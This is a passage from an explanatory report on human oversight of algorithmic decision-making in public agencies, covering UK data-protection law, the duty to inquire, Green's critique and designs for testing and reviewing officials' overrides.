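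The official must apply the criteria to every decision, and the agency should record how she was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. On this reading, the 200 files that officials read in full may pass the test, while the 800 that they confirm from a summary in the same month probably fail it. Those 800 applicants would then be entitled to the safeguards.

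In the draft, the ICO considers that a system makes no decision of its own if it only applies a simple rule set by a person, such as which payment cards a business accepts. An agency might argue that comparing someone's income with a legal limit is also just applying a simple rule. But the ICO does treat a benefits system that assesses entitlement through profiling as making decisions, so the answer may depend on how much evaluation the software does. The exemption for simple rules is the ICO's interpretation and is not in the new articles.

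Agencies cannot yet treat the guidance as settled. In a May 2026 draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) noted evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The pending complaint about IPIC and the EMRT could give the ICO an early chance to say how much review is enough. Ministers could also settle some cases, since Article 22D lets them specify, with Parliament's approval, when human involvement counts as meaningful.

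The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so having an override button would keep a decision out of that category even if no one ever pressed it.

### Knowing enough about the tool

A duty that predates all these rules may require officials to know something about the software itself. In 1976, a newly elected council in Tameside decided to keep its selective grammar schools and drop an approved plan to replace them. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate, so the education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time and ordered it to go ahead with the plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and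 taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

Huq argues that this duty to inquire extends to AI. Where software materially influences a decision, the authority should check whether the software is suitable and reliable, as well as looking into the facts of the case. The more it relies on the software, the more it should find out. In the cleaner's case, the office would need to know how often a recommendation to refuse is wrong for people whose jobs have just ended. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns councils that an authority may have trouble defending its decision if it can't explain where its key inputs come from or how good they are.

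The duty has limits, however. The courts let an authority choose its own inquiries and step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because another check would have been sensible. Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is demanding enough and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a system's reliability may become central to whether the decision was rational. If the office measured its error rate two years ago and the register has changed since, a court applying Craig's approach might insist on a new test, while one applying the ordinary standard might accept the old figure.

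Other parts of public law lead to a similar conclusion. Sales suggests that courts should ask whether the official considered the system's accuracy in live use, the relevance of its inputs and what it leaves out. He also warns that an official who follows an algorithm unthinkingly may unlawfully "fetter" her discretion, which means failing to exercise a choice that the law has given her. These views come from a lecture and a blog post, which are not binding. Applicants would also find such failures hard to prove, because they may need technical documents and expert witnesses in a type of case that courts normally decide on written evidence.

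### Canada and the United States

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so an agency cannot avoid it by adding a person. The agency's Algorithmic Impact Assessment places each system in one of four impact levels. Green notes that, for high-risk systems, the 2021 version of the Directive required human intervention during the process and a final decision by a person. This requirement is easier to verify than "meaningful" involvement, but an official who confirmed every output could satisfy it.

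In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which defined federal agencies' AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A system could therefore qualify even if an official made the final decision, much as in the SCHUFA case. Agencies had to test high-impact systems before use, monitor them, train their operators, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They could waive individual requirements in writing. The memorandum applied to agencies such as the Social Security Administration, but not to Kentucky's judges or to Allegheny County.

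### Green's objection

Green thinks that rules of this kind require the wrong thing of officials. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, eight guidance documents, and ten documents about the Allegheny tool and criminal-justice risk assessments in the United States. The mildest restrict solely automated decisions, others require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require meaningful human input. All are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but he argues that most research suggests they cannot do so reliably.

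This leads to his second objection, that if the law treats an official as a safeguard, an agency can adopt a faulty tool and point to her when anyone complains. The benefits office could answer criticism of its 60 wrong recommendations by saying that an official confirms every refusal. That answer might help the office under Article 22, but it does not show how many of the 60 she catches.

The evidence on the first objection is more mixed than Green suggests. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm, but child-protection staff in Allegheny County noticed many of the scores that a technical fault had made too low. The second objection still holds, because a rule that accepts any official's review gives offices the same legal protection whether their review works or not.

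Green would let agencies use algorithms and keep officials involved, but an agency would first have to justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, trustworthy and compatible with fundamental rights. It would also need evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The agency would then publish this justification, which would have to pass public review and receive democratic approval before the agency could use the tool.

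In the invented office, overrides help if they cut the number of mistakes from 60 to 38. But if officials working without the software would make only 30 mistakes, the software has made decisions worse, and the office should not use it even if the override button works well.

Such evidence takes time and money. The trial in Larimer County ran for more than a year, and a small municipality could hardly repeat it for every tool it buys. Approval can also go out of date, so an agency would have to renew its justification from time to time. The Home Office's asylum summaries, for example, seemed less reliable after the launch than in the pilots. Municipalities could share some of the cost if a national body tested the tools that many of them use, but each office would still need to find out whether its own staff had the time and training to oversee them.

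### Someone to answer for the decision

Defenders of oversight rules can accept most of this and still want officials to have a legal power to override. Even if an official misses many mistakes, the cleaner can send that official her dismissal letter and challenge the decision if the official refuses to override. An official without that power might find the letter convincing but could only pass it on to someone else. OQ had no such person to turn to. SCHUFA said it did not make the lending decision, and the bank probably could not have explained the score.

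Sales offers several reasons for keeping a person in this position. When Parliament gives a decision to a particular person, handing it to someone or something else can let that person avoid responsibility for it. Being heard by another human has value apart from any new facts that come out. A prediction based on past behaviour takes little account of a person's capacity to change. In areas such as welfare and social housing, officials can act as "safety-valves" when a rule would produce an unfair result.

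This reply works best for people who know that they have something to dispute. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (2026) warned in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that gaps in regulation leave some without redress. Article 22C makes the problem worse, because its duty to provide information no longer applies once an official is meaningfully involved. The cleaner may know whom to write to but not that the refusal began with an out-of-date entry in a register.

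Having someone to complain to also doesn't help applicants who never complain, and evidence gathered beforehand matters most for them. Green's proposal and a legal power to override are therefore compatible. An agency could prove that its oversight works before adopting the software, and still identify in each refusal letter the data behind the recommendation and the official who can change the result.

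## Which designs make these features more likely to work?

An agency that wants officials to catch more mistakes can change the screen, the order of work, the choice of files or the later review. The table lists six designs and the time each would take in the hypothetical benefits office. Officials there read 200 of the month's 1,000 files in full, at 20 minutes each, and override 50 recommendations.

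| Design | How it should help | Extra time each month |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort for accepting and rejecting | Accepting stops being the quickest way to finish a file | About 16 hours, for a one-minute reason on 950 acceptances |
| A first judgment before the recommendation appears | Officials form a view that the software has not influenced | About 3 hours, for one minute on each of the 200 files |
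| Reasons and missing data on the screen | Officials can see where a mistake might be | About 3 hours, for ten seconds on every file |
| A reserved share of files for officials to choose | Officials can follow up what they know and the software does not | None, but they read fewer top-ranked files |
| Random checks of unflagged files | The office finds mistakes that the ranking misses | About 13 hours, for 40 files |
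| Review of acceptances as well as overrides | Someone may notice a wrong acceptance | About 32 hours, for a tenth of the acceptances |

### Changing the work on each file

An office that requires staff to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation can also require one for accepting it, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) whether override buttons are easy to reach. These are recommendations, not trial results. The main objection to requiring reasons for acceptances is that staff who must justify 950 of them will soon paste the same sentence into each. A single question for both choices, such as "Which document did you check?", would take seconds and be harder to answer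 with boilerplate.

Asking people for their own judgment before showing them the system's has better support. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell sharply at all levels of experience. In some radiology workflows, clinicians therefore make an initial judgment before they see the system's.

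*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 items on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 46 right and 76 wrong. Seeing its leading answers made people much more accurate on the items it got right but brought no meaningful gain on those it got wrong. This gap did not appear when people answered sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. The benefits office could copy this by asking "Does she still have this job?" before it shows the recommendation.

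Recording officials' first judgments also reveals how often they change their minds, which an override rate can't show. If officials initially disagree with 90 recommendations and override 50 of them, they changed their minds about the other 40.

Officials who make a first judgment may then defend it, as the Douglas County teams usually did when a score did not match theirs. This would lead to worse decisions where the software predicts better than the officials, as it did for most of the bail judges. A first judgment also helps little with the 800 files that officials confirm from a summary, because the summary repeats the software's data.

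### Reasons that justify and reasons to check

*Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes designs that make users weigh the evidence themselves from designs that explain the system or show how certain its output is. A large experiment by European Commission researchers suggests that explaining the system may not be enough.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received advice from one that used both. The second AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The screen marked each characteristic with plus or minus signs,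 so a woman might have a double minus beside "Female". Participants also read that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals followed the fair AI and the discriminatory AI equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those who used the discriminatory AI were biased against women. Even when the grades were two steps apart, they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, so they were not simply obeying the AI. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Both AI groups saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or worse without them.

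Other studies conflict on whether explanations help. The EDPS cites an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, in which wrong recommendations were harmful when they came with simple, easily read explanations. It also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that good explanations can reduce automation bias, particularly when the task is hard and the explanation is simple.

The conflict may arise because some explanations give the reader something to check, while others only make the result sound sensible. "Income over limit" justifies refusing the cleaner, while "earnings last updated five weeks ago" gives an official a reason to look for a letter. The EDPS similarly suggests that a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The office must therefore store the date and source of each item of data. It must also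 keep warnings rare, because officials will stop reading a notice that appears on every file. Even then, the software can warn only about gaps that its designers anticipated.

Some agencies have withheld reasons. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who built or managed machine-learning systems for public bodies in five countries, mostly public servants and contractors. The head of analytics at one tax agency did not give auditors the risk indicators for individual businesses, out of concern that they would base their investigations on those indicators instead of the model's result. Hiding the indicators may keep the auditors consistent, but it also makes a faulty indicator harder for them to spot.

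### Choosing files and checking the rest

The same interviews, from late 2016, show that agencies gave staff different instructions for using a ranked list. A regional police department asked its ethics committee how to use a list of vulnerable victims, and the committee advised working down the list and allocating resources in that order. Yet the department's head of analytics told Veale and colleagues that professional judgement "always overrides the system". Officers could presumably depart from the system when deciding what to do for a victim, while the list still determined whom they reached first.

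A police project in a large city let officers choose among the top three predictions, so they could pick the third if they thought it the most likely. The project's lead hoped this would stop them resenting the model, but all three options still came from the software.

A reserved share would go further. The benefits office could let officials choose 20 of the 200 files they read in full, from anywhere in the month's applications. If the 20 lowest-ranked files they gave up contained two mistakes, their own picks would need to contain more than two to justify the change. Twenty random picks from the 800 unread files would contain 0.6 mistakes on average. The tax audits in Senegal suggest that experienced officials can sometimes beat a ranking by a wide margin. The main objection is that officials may use their picks to pursue people they dislike or to help friends. Having officials write down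 their hunch before opening each file would make this easier to detect, and the office could end the scheme if the hunches did no better than chance.

The cases officials choose can also skew the software's predictions. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that intelligence staff had followed a tip and investigated car washes for human trafficking. The department had few other reports of trafficking, so the model predicted it only at car washes. Random checks guard against such feedback loops because they select files regardless of anyone's suspicions.

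Random checks take time to reveal a pattern, however. About 3 per cent of the 800 unread files contain a mistake, so 40 checks a month would find about one, and in roughly three months out of ten they would find none. Over a year, 480 checks would find about 14, enough to show whether one kind of applicant keeps appearing. The EDPS objects that sampling usually finds harm after the decision has taken effect and does nothing for people outside the sample. The office can meet the first objection by checking the sample before it sends out its decisions, and the second only indirectly, by correcting the faults it finds. The EDPS also recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain. The office would then have to adjust for the uneven sample when estimating its overall error rate.

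Reviewing acceptances can reveal automation bias in the files that officials do open. The EDPS checklist gives 10 per cent as an example sampling rate for decision logs, and says samples should include different outcomes, such as positive and negative ones. The reviewer should not know what the first official decided, because knowing it invites agreement. She also needs the original documents, or she will repeat any mistake from the register. This is the most expensive design in the table, and a small office may have nobody free to do it.

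Overrides need the same review as acceptances, because an office that examined only acceptances would miss officials who override for the wrong reasons. In the Commission's experiment, participants' choices followed their own stated preferences about gender and nationality as closely with an AI as without one.

### When an override uses something up

In some services an override also uses up a scarce resource, such as a place in supported housing, which is then unavailable if a stronger case comes later. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this problem mathematically.

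In the model, two households compete for one place in each period. The standing rule gives it to the household that is worse off. An official can override the rule and give it to the other household, which raises total welfare only if that household would benefit more. The gain from overriding is the difference in benefit, or zero if the worse-off household would benefit more. The official has a fixed number of overrides for a fixed number of periods. She sees the gain in the present case but not in later ones.

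She should override if the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override. This value is the threshold:

threshold = V(periods left after this one, overrides she has now) − V(periods left after this one, one override fewer)

Here V is the total welfare she can expect if she makes the best choices from then on.

A two-case example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the gain from overriding is 0 in half of all cases, 2 in a quarter and 10 in a quarter, an average of 3. The official has one override for two cases. In the second case she should use it for any gain, because it is worth nothing afterwards. Keeping it in the first case is therefore worth 3 on average, so she should save it if the gain is 2 and use it if the gain is 10. With this rule, the average total gain over both cases is 4.75, compared with 4.5 if she overrides the first time there is any gain.

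The threshold changes as time and overrides run out. With the same numbers, it would be:

| Cases left, including this one | One override left | Two overrides left |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 4.75 | 1.25 |
| Two | 3 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 0 |

With three cases left, a gain of 2 justifies an override if she has two but not if she has only one.

Pokharel and colleagues' main result is that how often the official should override depends on how the gains are distributed, not on their overall size. If every gain were 100 times larger, the thresholds would be too, and her choices would stay the same. But suppose the positive gains were 5 and 7 instead of 2 and 10. The average would still be 3, but every positive gain would exceed it, so she should override in half of all first cases instead of a quarter. Officials should wait where a rare case matters enormously, and override early and routinely where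 most gains are similar.

They then compared the model with homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, where caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in scarcer transitional housing. The odds that caseworkers departed from the usual rule were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. If they departed from it in 20 per cent of cases on those other weekdays, they would do so in about 24 per cent on Mondays. Departures were also more common in October, when the federal fiscal year begins, than in most later months. The odds in December were 41 per cent lower than in October.

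Vacancies also affected caseworkers' decisions. When the rule would have given someone transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers would send them to a shelter instead fell by about 5 per cent for each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week.

This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. The caseworkers had no formal budget of overrides, and no software recommended placements to them. The researchers inferred the "usual rule" from past placements, using a small decision tree and 34 facts about each household, so some apparent departures may be cases the tree described badly. Fewer staff work at weekends, so difficult cases may wait until Monday, and budgets reset in October. Pokharel and colleagues accept that their data cannot distinguish these explanations from deliberate rationing.

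They suggest that systems should help officials judge when to use an override as well as which cases deserve one. This makes sense for housing places, where an official could see how many are likely to open next month. It would be wrong for the cleaner's claim, because she is entitled to her payment no matter how many other refusals the official has already overridden. In a benefits office, the model is more useful as a warning that staff with limited time, or a supervisor who dislikes overrides, may ration them even without an announced limit.

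A cap on overrides also does not guarantee that officials will carry out the agency's policy. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) ran a simulation with a standard machine-learning dataset and found that decision-makers could significantly affect the results even when they could override only a limited number of recommendations. They propose telling officials what the policy is meant to achieve. For example, a Swedish caseworker who does not know whether her agency puts need or employment first cannot choose well which recommendations to override.

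### Learning from the log without punishing departures

Logged reasons can help an agency correct its rules. Suppose 30 of the benefits office's 50 overrides in a month are logged with the reason "job ended, register out of date". The team that maintains the rules looks for every file that month with an old register entry and a dismissal letter. If it finds 40, officials overrode three-quarters of them, and the rule is probably wrong. If it finds 400, officials accepted most of the recommendations, and the team has to find out what was different about the 30. The team can make this comparison only if the log also records accepted recommendations.

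A second reader then checks some of the files. The team tests a new rule, such as "wait for the employer's confirmation if the entry is more than a month old", on old cases and tells officials what it has changed. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the Commission's experiment, recommends that organisations document overrides, require an explanation for them, and review them for bias and for ways to improve the system. Participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. But feedback is often slow, and a lender gets none on the applicants it refused.

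The same log can make officials afraid to depart from the software. In Poland, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes to the computed profile because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. Targets can have a similar effect. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically calculated welfare debts between 2016 and 2019, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices, but many processed them without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

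The EDPS checklist lists override frequency as an example of a performance measure. Making it a target is risky because officials can meet it by changing how often they override, without reading any more carefully. The checklist's other example, the error detection rate, is a better measure because officials can raise it only by finding errors. Incentives can also distort the data. A tax official told Veale and colleagues that auditors who stood to gain from the fraud they found might let a first case grow before acting on it.

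One compromise is to separate the two uses of the log. The team that maintains the rules would receive the reasons without names. A reviewer outside the line of management would see a code for each official and sample acceptances and overrides at the same rate. The reviewer could ask for a name only if a troubling pattern persisted, such as an official overriding refusals mainly for one group of applicants. This makes favouritism slower to uncover, and in an office of five people everyone may guess whose code is whose.

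### A test before launch

The test proposed below is based on this evidence and adapts a baggage-screening method that the EDPS describes. In that method, software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them.

The benefits office would collect closed cases, so no applicant would be affected, for which two experienced officials had independently established the correct result from the original documents. The office would plant mistakes of the kinds it expects in live use, such as an old wage, a wrongly coded rule or a missing letter. Thirty officials, randomly split into three groups of ten, would then each decide 100 cases at their normal pace. The first group would see the recommendation straight away, and the second would record a judgment before seeing it. Each official in these two groups would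 face ten planted mistakes, and their screens would otherwise be identical. The third group would work without the software.

The table shows invented results. The bottom row applies them to 1,000 live cases, of which the software gets 60 wrong.

| | Recommendation first | Own judgment first | No software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 40% | 60% | Not applicable |
| False override rate | 1% | 3% | Not applicable |
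| Errors in 1,000 live cases | About 45 | About 52 | 50 |

Officials who judged first caught more of the planted mistakes but also rejected more correct recommendations, and made more errors overall. The office can see this only if it measures both rates separately. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives another reason to do so. In its experiment, showing people a recommendation did not change how well they performed, but changed how much evidence they needed before saying yes.

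The results would be approximate. Each of the first two groups would face only 100 planted mistakes, so one careless official could shift a group's catch rate by several points. People who know they are being tested also tend to take more care, so the catch rate in daily work would probably be lower. Random checks after launch would measure the difference.

Before the test begins, the office would publish the results that would stop the launch. For example, it might require officials with the software to make fewer errors than those without it, and to catch at least half of the planted wrongful refusals. If the catch rate for those refusals matched the overall rate, showing officials the recommendation first would meet only the first condition, and having them judge the case first would meet only the second. The office would then launch neither version and would have to correct the rules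 or the register and test again, even if it had already paid for the software.
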